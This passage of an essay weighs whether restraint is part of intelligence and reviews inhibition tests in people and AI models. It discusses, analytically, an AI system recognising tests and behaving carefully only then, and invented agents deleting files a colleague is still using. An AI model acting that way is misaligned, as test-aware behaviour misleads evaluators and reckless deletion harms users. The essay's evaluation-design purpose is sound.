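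Executive functions also help explain differences in school success that intelligence does not. The kindergarten paper cites several studies that found this, and adds that gifted children tend to have a large working memory but don't all have good executive functions. So a child like Jacob is quite possible. However, this evidence is about executive functions in general, so the advantage at school could come from working memory or flexibility as much as from inhibition.

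### High IQ scores after frontal-lobe damage

People with damage to the frontal lobes, which lie behind the forehead, may have serious trouble controlling their behaviour. The most famous case is Phineas Gage, the American railway foreman who survived an iron rod passing through his head in 1848. Miyake and colleagues write that patients with frontal damage cannot function well in everyday life, yet some do remarkably well on IQ tests. They cite reports by Antonio Damasio and by Tim Shallice and Paul Burgess.

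These patients show that IQ tests don't measure everything a person needs to run a life. But the cases don't show that the patients have lost inhibition, since poor planning or weak memory for intentions may also lead someone to mismanage a household. A normal IQ after an injury can also hide a decline. A man who scores 115 may have scored 130 before, and doctors seldom have the earlier result.

The neuroscientist John Duncan and others have questioned whether fluid intelligence survives frontal damage. Older IQ tests relied heavily on crystallized knowledge, and a patient may remember what "reluctant" means long after losing the ability to solve new problems. *A Meta-Analysis of Relationships between Measures of Wisconsin Card Sorting and Intelligence* describes this explanation, which attributes patients' normal IQ scores to a fault in the tests. *Intra- and Inter-individual Variability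 of Executive Functions* reports that later studies found frontal damage does lower scores on fluid-reasoning tests, particularly damage to regions that become active during many kinds of difficult task.

Roca, Manes, Duncan and colleagues (2014) go further in *The relationship between executive functions and fluid intelligence in schizophrenia*, writing that loss of fluid intelligence entirely explains how badly frontal patients do on some classic executive tests. The patients do no worse than healthy people with equally low fluid scores. The tests are card sorting, where the person has to notice that the sorting rule has changed, verbal fluency, where the person lists as many words of a given kind as possible, and a task that requires joining numbers and letters in alternating order. None of them isolates inhibition, although some psychologists think card sorting involves it.

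*The Influence of Fluid Intelligence, Executive Functions and Premorbid Intelligence on Memory* includes the Stroop task, and its results contradict this account. Frontal patients scored below healthy people by 0.46 standard deviations in fluid intelligence, 0.69 on the Stroop task and 1.30 in verbal fluency. The differences on the Stroop task and in verbal fluency remained significant after the researchers controlled for fluid intelligence. In this study at least, fluid intelligence did not account for the patients' difficulty with the Stroop task, and the two groups of researchers disagree about verbal fluency.

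Patients with damage on the left side also did worse on the Stroop task than those with damage on the right, although the analysis found no significant difference in fluid intelligence between the two groups. This may be evidence that inhibition depends on particular parts of the frontal lobes, but some of the patients with left-side damage may have had trouble with words rather than with inhibition. The Stroop task and verbal fluency both use words, and in most people the left side of the brain handles more of language processing than the right.

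Researchers also disagree about whether frontal damage lowers fluid reasoning. Daniel Tranel and colleagues found no link between frontal damage and lower scores on the matrix section of a Wechsler IQ test. Loss of fluid intelligence probably explains much, but not all, of what looks like a separate executive problem after frontal damage. The patients with high IQ scores are still evidence that an IQ test can miss an important ability, but they are much weaker evidence that this ability is inhibition.

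### Whether inhibition is one ability

Comparing inhibition with intelligence makes sense only if inhibition tasks measure the same thing. In 2018, Alodie Rey-Mermet, Miriam Gade and Klaus Oberauer doubted that they do. They used six tasks that supposedly measure inhibition of habitual responses and five for resistance to distraction. *Other Language Proficiency Predicts Unique Variance in Verbal Fluency* reports that their data could not show whether there was one inhibition factor or two, or whether two factors would be correlated. In their study and in others, each factor mostly reflected a single task. They therefore urged psychologists to "stop thinking about inhibition" as a general ability.

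This objection also applies to Friedman's comparison. Extracting what several tasks have in common is supposed to give a purer measure of inhibition, but it fails if the result mostly reflects one task. A weak link with intelligence might then be mainly about that task rather than inhibition.

Hedge and colleagues raise a related problem, the low reliability of the scores. About 100 students took the tasks twice, three weeks apart. A reliability of 1 would mean that a task gave every student the same score both times, and 0 would mean that the two sets of scores were unrelated. Results from the two groups of students were:

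| Measure | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong presses in the go/no-go task | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Stroop cost | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Stopping time | 0.36 | 0.49 |

The standard error for stopping time was 39 ms in the first group. For the woman in the earlier example, the true stopping time would probably be between 191 and 269 ms, with about a one in three chance that it falls outside that range. Verbruggen and colleagues also warn that 50 trials with a stop signal may be enough to compare groups but too few to assess an individual.

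The Stroop effect is nevertheless one of the most dependable findings in psychology. In one large replication project, every attempt to reproduce it succeeded. Hedge and colleagues call the combination of a dependable effect and unreliable individual scores a paradox, and explain it by how reliability works. If we ignore changes that affect everyone between the two sessions:

reliability = variance between people / (variance between people + error variance)

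Suppose a task measures each person's slowdown with a standard error of 15 ms, which gives an error variance of 15² = 225. If people's true slowdowns have a standard deviation of 30 ms, the reliability is 900 / (900 + 225) = 0.80. If the standard deviation is only 12 ms, the reliability is 144 / (144 + 225) = 0.39, even though the measurement is just as precise. Experimenters like tasks that affect everyone in much the same way because the effect is easy to reproduce, but those tasks are poor for ranking people.

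Unreliable scores also weaken correlations. If inhibition and intelligence truly correlated at 0.5, and the two tests had reliabilities of 0.43 and 0.9, the expected observed correlation would be only 0.5 × √(0.43 × 0.9), or about 0.31. A low correlation between a single inhibition task and IQ is therefore poor evidence that the two abilities are unrelated.

But noise doesn't seem to explain all the disagreement between inhibition tasks. In Hedge's data, wrong presses in the go/no-go task correlated at 0.52 with stopping time, and at 0.90 after correcting for unreliability. Stroop cost correlated with stopping time at only −0.06, and at −0.11 after the same correction. This suggests that the two stopping tasks measure largely the same ability and that the Stroop task measures a different one. But the corrected figures are rough estimates, and students who preferred speed to accuracy may have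 done badly on both stopping tasks for that reason alone.

Tasks may also fail to correlate because people handle the same conflict differently in different settings. *Strategy and Processing Speed Eclipse Individual Differences in Control Ability* used two versions of the Simon task, in which people respond to a feature of an object and must ignore which side of the screen it is on. The versions differed only in how the trials were arranged, yet it found no correlation between people's ability to handle the conflict in one and in the other. Few psychologists would conclude from this that the two versions measure separate abilities.

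Later attempts to find a common factor have given mixed results. *Individual Differences in Inhibitory Control* found one only after adjusting for the trade-off between speed and accuracy, and only four of its six tasks contributed significantly. *Executive function and the continued influence of misinformation* found none. *Age-related change in inhibitory processes when controlling working memory capacity* found a single factor across age groups, though it depended partly on processing speed and working memory. Better tasks may help settle this. *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* reports that tasks redesigned to encourage people to process the conflicting information gave reliable scores for individuals in fewer than 100 trials each.

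### What an intelligence score implies about a person's inhibition

The human evidence doesn't support treating a high reasoning score as proof of good inhibitory control. A high score may make good inhibitory control somewhat more likely, because it reflects working-memory updating, which is related to inhibition. But a psychologist who needs to know about a particular person's inhibitory control has to test it directly.

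The evidence also doesn't show that intelligence and inhibition are independent. The case for independence relies on low correlations from noisy tasks and on patients whose difficulties may partly reflect lost fluid intelligence. Psychologists shouldn't replace IQ with a single "inhibition" score either. Someone who stops quickly when a tone sounds may still be easily distracted by the wrong word, so an inhibition test has to resemble the situation that matters.

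Even a perfectly reliable stopping time would leave out a lot of what people mean by self-control. In the laboratory, the experimenter tells people when to hold back, and they have agreed to try. Jacob may stop as quickly as anyone when he hears a tone, but in the classroom he has to notice for himself that he shouldn't shout, and he has to care. Hedge's students also filled in a questionnaire about their impulsive habits, and its five scales had reliabilities between 0.70 and 0.89, higher than those of most of the tasks. But in a questionnaire like this, people report what they usually do, and they may be capable of much more self-control than they usually show.

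## Whether restraint is an ability or a disposition

Jacob may shout because he can't hold back, or he may be able to hold back and not do it. Psychologists distinguish optimal performance, which they measure by telling people exactly what to do and asking for their best, from typical performance, where people decide for themselves how to treat a task. A test of general intelligence that omits restraint is incomplete if restraint is an ability. If restraint is a disposition, meaning something a system tends to do, a capability test can reasonably ignore it, as long as somebody tests for it elsewhere.

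### The case for counting restraint as part of intelligence

Getting the right answer often requires holding back. *What intelligence tests miss* (Stanovich and West, 2014) discusses a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs 10p. The bat would then cost £1.10 and the total £1.20, so the right answer is 5p. Many students at MIT, Princeton and Harvard got it wrong. Anyone who can add can check whether 10p is right, so the main difficulty is distrusting that first answer long enough to check it.

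Replacing a first answer takes the mental capacity to suppress it and work out a better one. Thompson (2018) adds that it also takes the motivation or disposition to try. Even a puzzle with one correct answer may therefore partly measure a disposition.

Intelligence scores predict this sort of thinking only weakly. Stanovich and West report correlations of roughly 0.20 to 0.35 between intelligence and various tests of probabilistic and scientific reasoning, so the two share only about 4% to 12% of their variance. Most of these studies tested university students, whose narrow range of ability lowers correlations, but Stanovich and West say that large discrepancies remain possible after correcting for that. Stanovich calls the extreme case "dysrationalia", which he defines in Scientific American's *Rational and Irrational Thought* as an inability to think and behave rationally despite adequate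 intelligence.

How likely people are to make some classic errors is almost unrelated to their intelligence when each person sees only one version of a problem. For example, one group might read that a treatment saves 90 patients in 100, and another that 10 in 100 die. Nobody sees both descriptions, so nothing prompts people to check whether they would judge the two alike. This suggests that intelligence helps less when people have to notice for themselves that they should think again.

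Stanovich and West don't count restraint as part of intelligence. They want a separate test of rationality, and they write that "no scientific purpose is served by fusing these concepts". Their evidence counts against treating an IQ score as a measure of good thinking in general, but it doesn't show that the word "intelligence" should cover everything good thinking requires.

Other writers do count the ability to refuse as part of intelligence. O'Reilly's *Intelligence and Comprehension* compares a dog and a child who are both told to do their homework. Only the child can refuse, because the dog doesn't know what homework is. Refusal can therefore be almost as good a sign of understanding as obedience, and the essay concludes that intelligence includes the ability to disobey. This is a reasonable point about understanding, but disobedience is different from restraint, since a child who runs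 around after being told to sit is disobeying without restraining himself.

Barry Buck applies a similar idea to GPT-6 Astra in a newspaper-style column he wrote with Claude Opus 4.8: "a mind that cannot want, and cannot refuse, isn't general intelligence". The public version of Astra does refuse some requests, so Buck must mean refusing because the mind would rather do something else. An employee who skips work to draw comics has a will of his own, but few employers would say he shows restraint.

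An early definition of AGI also seems to require restraint. Burnell and colleagues quote a 2007 book whose definition includes "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control". But "autonomous self-control" may only mean that the system runs without an operator.

*What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) lists 23 requirements, none of which is inhibition or refusal. The closest is "institutional intelligence", under which a system must be able to reason about and act in accordance with the legal philosopher Lon Fuller's eight principles of law, such as that laws should be clear, public and not retroactive. Most of these principles are duties of lawmakers, so it isn't obvious how someone who merely lives under the law would act in accordance with them. Understanding rules also doesn't make people follow them, since someone can know tax law well and still evade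 taxes.

Bakshi's method is more useful here than his list. He defines general intelligence as the capacity to acquire and use skills in any domain, given enough time and information. He counts a property as a requirement only if a system without it would fail to meet this definition across some significant range of domains. A system that could never withhold a habitual move would fail at many tasks, including the Tower of Hanoi. A system that could withhold the move but usually didn't would still have the capacity to learn those tasks. By this standard, general intelligence requires the ability to hold back, but not the disposition to do so.

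### The case for keeping values separate

The best-known argument for separating capability from values is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. He uses "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". A brilliant machine's only final goal might be to count the grains of sand on a particular island.

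Bostrom answers the objection that a sufficiently intelligent agent would work out what is right and then want to do it. His first reply draws on David Hume, who thought that beliefs can't move anyone to act without a desire. But the thesis doesn't depend on Hume. Even if some beliefs can motivate by themselves, an agent might have a desire strong enough to override them, or might be highly intelligent without ever forming those beliefs.

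Bostrom also borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, an imaginary man who plans carefully for his future but doesn't care about any pain he will suffer on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild ache on a Wednesday. Parfit thinks this preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, but says the man could still be excellent at getting what he wants, and so highly intelligent.

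Stanovich is more demanding about rationality. In *Rationality, Bias, Politics, and AI* he describes how people can use hypothetical reasoning to criticise their own goals. A gambler who plans every detail of his trips to the casino, but never asks whether he should go, would fail to do this. But since Stanovich separates rationality from intelligence, he and Bostrom can agree that the gambler may be very intelligent.

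The orthogonality thesis is about what is possible, not what is common. Bostrom says in a footnote that it may be hard in practice to give a superintelligent system a particular goal. *General Purpose Intelligence* defends a narrower version, arguing that if people can build human-level AI at all, they can build it with an extremely broad range of goals. Neither claim rules out a correlation between intelligence and restraint in the systems that companies build, but researchers would have to look for one. If the thesis is true, nobody can certify that a system has restraint just because it is intelligent.

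The orthogonality thesis also leaves room for restraint, because it separates intelligence only from final goals. Suppose a machine's goal is to have as many paperclips as possible. If it can't resist turning its only wire-making machine into paperclips today, it will have fewer next year, which makes it less intelligent on Bostrom's definition. The burglar who keeps still behind the curtain shows the kind of intelligence this machine lacks. Both sides can therefore accept that inhibition that serves a goal is part of intelligence, and that a test offered as proof of general intelligence should include it.

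The disagreement is about restraint that the agent's own goals don't require. Such restraint doesn't raise the score under any definition that counts only goals achieved, such as Legg and Hutter's. A robot that knocks over a vase to cross a room faster scores higher than one that goes around it, unless the reward takes the vase into account. People who accept such a definition can still care a great deal about the vase, but they would rely on safety tests to protect it. Testing capability and safety separately is sound as long as nobody treats the capability score as sufficient grounds for using the robot in a home.

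### Why more restraint is not always better

Dispositions are also worth measuring separately in practice, because a system can have too much caution as well as too little. More capability, by contrast, never makes a system worse at a task, at least in the usual models of test performance. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of choosing between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The average payoffs are $10, $15 and $5, so the second option is best. A timid system takes the first option and a reckless one takes the third, while a system between the two takes the second.

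They model this by giving each question an "ideal band" with a lower and an upper limit:

chance of success = A × σ(a × (θ − lower limit)) × σ(a × (upper limit − θ))

Here θ is the system's tendency, in this case its aversion to risk, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The number a sets how sharply success falls off at the limits, and A makes the chance of success exactly 1 in the middle of the band. For the money question, the limits are −3 and 1 on a scale that runs roughly from −3 (reckless) to 3 (very cautious). If a starts at 1 and the model then adjusts it for the width of the band, a system at −1 always succeeds, one at 1 succeeds about 54% of the time, and one at 3 about 4% of the time. Removing the upper limit turns the formula into a standard model of ability, in which a higher θ always raises the chance of success.

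Romero-Alvarado and colleagues shifted the tendencies of six families of language models in both directions and measured the results. A tendency estimated on one set of questions predicted behaviour on others, and tendencies and capabilities together predicted performance better than either alone. They made the questions easy so that tendencies rather than skill would decide the answers, and they used a language model, GPT-4.1, to set the bands. The results are therefore good evidence that dispositions can affect performance, but weak evidence about how much they matter in ordinary work. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) extends the method to more traits and shifts models along each scale with system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation.

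### Where Google DeepMind draws the line

Google DeepMind's framework of ten faculties includes one part of restraint in its account of general intelligence and excludes another. Burnell and colleagues list inhibitory control among the executive functions, alongside planning and working memory. Their appendix defines it as the ability to suppress or change a learned or habitual response in favor of a more controlled one that better suits the goal. They classify willingness to take risks and alignment with human values as propensities, which they leave out of the taxonomy but describe as critical for deployment decisions.

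Bakshi's standard and Bostrom's definition suggest the same line, and it is defensible. But the definition of inhibitory control covers less than the word "inhibition" may suggest. The inhibited response must be learned or habitual, so declining a harmful action the system has never considered doesn't clearly count. The definition also doesn't specify whose goal a response must suit, or whether that goal is a good one.

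A test of inhibitory control could even reward the opposite of restraint. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, so refusal may be a model's habitual response. If someone gives the model the goal of building a weapon, a model that suppresses its habit of refusing fits the definition of inhibitory control quite well. For a good score to be reassuring, evaluators have to choose tasks in which holding back is both useful and right.

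The taxonomy comes closest to covering restraint for other people's sake under social cognition, which includes the ability to recognise, understand and act according to social norms. Because this too is an ability rather than a disposition, a system could score in the 99th percentile on it, and on everything else, and still take reckless risks when nobody had asked it to be careful.

### A test with two conditions

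An evaluator can help separate ability from disposition by giving a system the same task twice, once with an explicit instruction to hold back and once without. If the system fails even with the instruction, that suggests it lacks the ability. If it fails only without the instruction, it seems to have the ability but not to be disposed to use it.

Suppose that an AI agent has to free up disk space by deleting old copies of files. In 100 trials, a note beside the file makes clear that a colleague is still working on it, so the agent should leave it alone. In another 100, there is no note and the agent should delete the file. The evaluator runs all 200 trials twice, and in one of the runs adds the instruction "Leave any file that someone is still using." Four invented systems might produce these results:

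| System | In-use files deleted, with instruction | In-use files deleted, without instruction | Old copies correctly deleted in each run |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 of 100 | 65 of 100 | 98 of 100 |
| B | 2 of 100 | 58 of 100 | 98 of 100 |
| C | 2 of 100 | 4 of 100 | 97 of 100 |
| D | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 5 of 100 |

System A seems to lack the ability, because it deletes most of the files even when told not to. It deleted five fewer files with the instruction than without it, but with 100 trials in each run, that difference could easily be luck. System B can hold back almost perfectly but usually doesn't unless told to. System C holds back without being told. System D has the best record on files in use only because it hardly deletes anything, which is why the test needs the trials where deleting is right.

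A capability test would normally report only the run with the instruction, where B and C do equally well. The run without it would be much more useful to someone deciding which of them to give access to the company's files.

### Where the test breaks down

The test stops working if a system can tell it is being tested. Suppose that B recognises the test in 90% of the trials without the instruction, and in those it behaves as carefully as if it had received the instruction. It would then delete about 8 files in use out of 100 (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 58) and look much more like C, even though it deletes 58 in ordinary use. This needn't involve scheming, since training on many similar tests could teach a model to be careful in settings that look like tests. But Bostrom points out that an agent can benefit from convincing others that it will keep its commitments. Good behaviour without the instruction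 is therefore weaker evidence than bad behaviour, which a system has less reason to fake.

The instruction may also supply information. If B never noticed the note, or didn't realise that deleting the file would harm anyone, its problem is attention or knowledge, not disposition. Stanovich and West describe a case of missing knowledge. A disease affects one person in 1,000, and a test for it catches every case but also gives a false alarm for 5% of healthy people. When asked how likely someone who tests positive is to have the disease, people most often answer 95%. The true figure is about 2%, because roughly 50 healthy people test positive for every person who is ill. Telling people not to rush won't help if they have never learned to take the rarity of a disease into account.

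An evaluator can check for this with a third run that tells B "Priya is still using this file" but gives no instruction. If B now leaves the file alone, it probably hadn't noticed or understood the note. If B deletes the file anyway, disposition is the better explanation.

Failure with the instruction is ambiguous too, because System A might understand the instruction and be able to follow it, but ignore it. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence (having a capability) from performance (successfully showing it). One clear success under a different wording or a stronger incentive would suggest that A has at least some of the ability. Repeated failure makes a lack of ability more likely but can't prove it, because A might still succeed under a wording no one has tried.

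Finally, a system's default isn't always clear. A developer could put the line about files in use into the system prompt of every copy of B it sells. Customers would then get a system that behaves like C, although the model had not changed, and a customer who could edit the prompt could remove the line. A result without the instruction therefore describes the model together with a particular prompt and harness, and an evaluator has to report all three.

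## Tests of inhibitory control given to AI systems

When AI companies release a model, they rarely publish a test of whether it can hold back a habitual response when told to. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) surveys the launch documents of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which together report results on 37 benchmarks. The paper uses an existing list that sorts mental abilities into three tiers by how far AI has come with each. Understanding language is in the most advanced tier, planning and working memory are in the middle tier, and inhibitory control is in the tier labelled "rarely explored". GPT-5.2 judged which abilities each benchmark tests, and the benchmark was placed in the tier of the least explored of them. Nearly all the benchmarks fell in the middle tier.

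The label "rarely explored" came from the borrowed list, not from the survey's results. Mineault and colleagues found that launch documents contain few tests of any ability in that tier. They relied on a language model's judgement, though they repeated the sorting 50 times to check how stable it was. Companies may also run tests that they leave out of launch documents.

The survey names two clear exceptions, neither because it tests inhibition. ARC-AGI-2 counts because finding and following new rules requires cognitive flexibility, and τ²-bench, a simulation of customer support, because it requires social reasoning. Inhibition is also missing from the six areas in which Mineault and colleagues want more data. They mention the Stroop task, but as a test of cognitive flexibility in which the rules switch, whereas in the usual version the rule stays the same.

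In March 2026 Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind listed executive functions, including inhibition, among the five abilities that most needed better tests. The company opened a contest for such tests on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions. Entrants had a month to submit, and the prizes totaled $200,000. The two best tests of executive functions would each earn $10,000.

### What a habit is in a language model

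A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word. Its habitual response is the answer that its training or the earlier conversation makes most likely when it has no instruction to answer differently.

Suppose a model is shown the word "red" printed in blue ink. With no instruction, it might give "red" a probability of 90% and "blue" 5%. When the user asks for the ink colour, these might change to 30% and 65%. If the model always gives its most likely answer, it would be correct, and would score the same as a model that gave "red" only 1%. If it sampled answers according to their probabilities, it would say "red" in about three trials out of ten.

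The probabilities a model assigns to answers can show interference that doesn't appear in its accuracy, much as response times do in people. *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2025) used the flanker task, in which a person responds to the middle letter of a row and ignores the others. When the other letters called for a different response, models gave the correct answer a lower probability, even on trials they got right.

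*Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) tested whether 11 models could set aside the usual meanings of familiar words when a prompt redefined them. A prompt might state, for example, that "hot" means "cold" in this document. The old meaning interfered in 70% of cases when the new meaning was its opposite, and in 92% when the new meaning was arbitrary. On average, the old meaning interfered in all four kinds of redefinition tested, whether the prompt presented the new meaning as a glossary entry, a game rule or part of a technical document.

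The same question can prompt different habitual answers from people and models. For example, the bat-and-ball puzzle can be changed to: "A bat and a ball cost £1.10 together, and the bat costs £1. How much is the ball?" The answer is then 10p, which is what most people would say immediately. A model trained on thousands of copies of the original puzzle may instead give 5p, the well-known correct answer to that version. Altered riddles work by making the remembered answer wrong.

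A model that answers an altered riddle wrongly may have failed to inhibit its memory of the original, or it may have taken the change for a typing mistake and answered the puzzle it thought the user meant. A researcher could take an altered bat-and-ball question and ask it about a kettle and a spoon instead. If the model gets only the kettle version right, arithmetic isn't the problem. Adding "The wording is exactly as intended" to the bat-and-ball version would then help to separate a strong memory from a reasonable guess about what the user meant.

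### Stroop tests with long lists

In a study published in *PNAS Nexus* in June 2026, Suketu Patel, Hongbin Wang and Jin Fan gave models images of colour words and asked them to name the ink colour. According to EurekAlert!'s *AI fails classic attention test*, OpenAI's GPT-4o got 91% right on lists of five words printed in mismatched colours, 57% on lists of ten and 15% on lists of 40. The accuracy of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed steady up to 20 words but fell to 24% at 40. When a list mixed matching and mismatched words, accuracy on the mismatched ones fell to nearly zero. Dolan (2026), in *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test*, reports lower accuracy at 40 words (1% for GPT-4o and 10% for Claude), probably because those figures come from the mixed lists.

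The study's controls suggest that the conflict between word and colour probably caused the models' errors. The models could distinguish the colours, since they named them almost perfectly when strings of the letter X replaced the words. According to the abstract, reproduced in Neuroscience News' *Stroop Test Exposes Inherent LLM Flaw*, they also read the words almost perfectly, and their accuracy remained excellent when word and colour matched. They could evidently keep their place in a long list too, and people also stay accurate on long lists.

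GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet date from 2024, so their scores don't show how current models perform. EurekAlert! reports similar results for GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5, but these 2025 models also predate GPT-6 Astra.

Patel thinks the failures reveal a limit of the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. He believes it lacks a mechanism that lets a goal firmly override a strong habit. But he also told Dolan that with more training data the models could probably handle longer lists, and that this would be control of one task rather than control in general. His theory therefore needs a test other than the Stroop task, because its supporters could dismiss any improvement on that task as practice. One option is to train a model in a new habit, such as answering "seven" to every picture of a triangle, and see whether it can drop the habit when told to.

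Shorter Stroop tests give more mixed results. *Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models* (2025) found that accuracy fell from 85% to 57% when an image and its text disagreed. But on its Stroop tasks, 37 of 43 models did about equally well at reading the word and naming the colour.

*Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) tested SigLIP-2, a model that judges how well a caption fits an image. When a colour word appeared in ink of a different colour, SigLIP-2 matched the word correctly every time but the ink colour only 5% to 6% of the time, below the 10% or so expected from guessing among ten colours. This is good evidence of a bias towards words, but weaker evidence about inhibition, because SigLIP-2 wasn't following an instruction to ignore the word.

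### A wider comparison with people

In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave text versions of 13 psychological tasks to 54 open-weight models, which anyone can download, and compared the results with published data from people. Their Stroop task used a written colour label instead of coloured ink. People's accuracy fell from 97.6% when the word and colour did not conflict to 92.5% when they did, while the models' average fell from 92.6% to 55.5%. The models answered with the word they were supposed to ignore on 38% of the conflicting trials, compared with 4% for people.

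The nine models with at least 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) did much better on two of the three control tasks:

| Measure | All 54 models | Nine largest models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra errors from conflict, Stroop | 37 points | 9 points | 5 points |
| Extra errors from conflict, flanker | 13 points | 16 points | 6 points |
| Wrong presses, go/no-go | 25% | 0% | 21% |

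With so few large models, the difference from people on the Stroop task could easily be due to chance. The flanker figures are harder to interpret because only 18 of the 54 models did reliably better than guessing when there was no conflict. Conflict can't make a model that is already guessing much less accurate, so the average across all the models understates its effect. Among the 18 models that did better than guessing, conflict raised the error rate by 38 percentage points.

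The perfect go/no-go result doesn't show that large models have better inhibition than people. People press wrongly largely because they get into a habit of pressing quickly. The text version removed the time limit and kept the recent trials in view, so a model only had to apply a written rule to each colour word.

None of the human participants did the text versions, so some of the gap between models and people may come from the change of format. Hou and colleagues also tested no closed models such as GPT or Claude, so the results don't show how the leading commercial models would do.

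### Strong memory with weak control

In people, inhibition correlates with updating working memory. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2026) looked for a similar link in six open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. All six could repeat 50 digits almost perfectly, while people typically manage about seven. The models also did better than people at remembering items while checking sums.

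The same models did badly on the flanker task. The 2025 version of the study reports almost perfect accuracy when all the letters called for the same response, and about 40% to 60% when they conflicted, compared with 93% to 96% in people. There were two possible answers, so on conflicting trials guessing would have scored 50%, and always following the surrounding letters would have scored zero. The models may have followed those letters about half the time, or they may not have understood which letter was in the centre, a possibility that de Langis and colleagues raise.

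On card sorting, where the correct rule changes without warning, the models were right on 27% to 44% of trials. People usually get 70% to 80%. Between 31% and 50% of the models' answers followed the previous rule, and these errors didn't become rarer with more feedback on the new one. Mineault and colleagues saw a similar problem when they asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, for an app with chess puzzles. The agent kept producing impossible positions after repeated corrections, although it had a chess library that could have checked them.

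The six models show that a system can have an excellent memory and still do poorly on these control tasks, but they are too few to establish that memory and control are unrelated in AI systems. Two small reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, did better on the flanker task but not on card sorting.

### Outdated information in a conversation

A habit can also form within a single conversation. In *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun (2025) gave models a stream of facts in which later entries replaced earlier ones, as new pulse readings would in a patient's hospital log, then asked for the latest value. The correct value came just before the question, but accuracy fell towards zero as outdated values accumulated.

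Accuracy declined log-linearly, falling by about the same number of percentage points each time the number of outdated values doubled. To use invented figures, if accuracy were 90% after ten outdated values and 70% after 20, it would be about 50% after 40. *Learning to Forget* (2026) notes that the models kept returning values that later entries had replaced, rather than making random errors. Telling the models to ignore earlier entries helped only a little. By the two-condition test in the previous section, failure despite such an instruction suggests a lack of ability more than a lack of disposition.

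*LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) repeated the comparison with 39 models of up to 2.5 trillion parameters. In every model, old information disrupted recall of new information more than new information disrupted recall of old, by an average of 1.73 standard deviations. People usually show the opposite pattern, so these mistakes are likely to surprise someone who expects a model to forget as a person does.

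These errors may be failures of search as well as of inhibition. The model has to find the last of many similar entries, and it could do this badly without any particular bias towards the earlier ones. Wang and Sun attribute the errors to a limit on working memory, but they also call for models that are better at suppressing irrelevant content.

A simpler test of overriding a recent habit comes from research on infants. A baby finds a toy in box A several times, then watches someone hide it in box B, and still reaches for A. Most babies make this "A-not-B" error between about 8 and 12 months and then grow out of it. *In-Context Learning May Not Elicit Trustworthy Reasoning* (2024) reports A-not-B errors in language models. A text equivalent would be a run of multiple-choice questions whose answer is always A, followed by one whose answer is B. The models it tested are at least two years old,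 so its results are weak evidence about current ones.

### Whether reasoning and code count as inhibition

Some of the models in Patel's study occasionally wrote a program to identify the ink colours, and usually got everything right when they did. Patel considers this cheating. A person could similarly blur their vision until they couldn't read the words, and the psychologist would discard the result. Patel also considers it cheating for a model to use chain-of-thought reasoning, in which it works through a problem in writing before answering.

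His objection is convincing when a model uses code, because a program that measures pixels faces no conflict between the word and the ink colour. It is less convincing when a model reasons in writing. A model that writes "the word is red, but the question is about the ink, which is blue" has identified the conflict and resolved it in favour of the goal. This comes close to Burnell and colleagues' definition of inhibitory control, which requires a more controlled response but not a fast one.

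de Langis and colleagues left reasoning models out of their 2025 study for a different reason. The human tasks prevent deliberate thinking by demanding quick answers, so a model that deliberates is not doing the same task. This is a good reason to exclude such models from a comparison with people. But an employer who wants to know whether an AI agent will follow a changed instruction cares about the system as it will run, including its reasoning and tools. For that purpose the more useful question is whether the model starts to deliberate when nobody has warned it about a conflict. Most of these experiments can't answer that, because they give the warning. *Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models* (2025), for example, told its models, "Do not read what the words say."

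There is also little evidence that these tasks measure a single ability in models. Hou and colleagues grouped the Stroop, flanker and go/no-go tasks together as cognitive control and sorted the other ten tasks into four more groups. They then tested whether they could predict a model's score on a task better by adding its scores on the rest of the group to its general level of performance. Predictions improved by about 3%, which was not statistically reliable, and 15% of random groupings did at least as well. Scores on inhibition tasks often fail to correlate in people too, but the result still makes a good Stroop score weak evidence that a model will ignore an outdated instruction.

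### Inhibition in ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 gives some indirect credit for inhibition, because repeating a failed plan uses up actions. In the hypothetical game described earlier, the exit stays closed until two shapes match. If a person needs 20 actions for a level and a system uses 20 plus another 10 walking to the closed exit, the system scores 44%.

But a system that spends the same ten actions exploring a dead end also scores 44%, so the score can't be used to tell exploration from a possible failure to suppress a habit. A model could also consider and reject the tempting move a hundred times without losing a point, because thinking between moves isn't penalized.

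The scoring rules never reward stopping or declining. An unfinished level earns nothing, so a system can't improve its score by giving up. People have finished every game in the benchmark, so it is never correct to conclude that a game can't be finished. The game doesn't change until the player acts, so waiting achieves nothing, whereas on a no-go trial waiting is the right response. Some levels may well require a player to avoid a tempting object, but only so that the player can win by doing something else.

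Astra's 99.9% could therefore reflect excellent inhibition or games that seldom required it. A month earlier, Mineault and colleagues had cited the ARC-AGI series as evidence that models adapt poorly to new rules. Astra's result weakens that claim about flexibility but leaves the question about inhibition mostly open.

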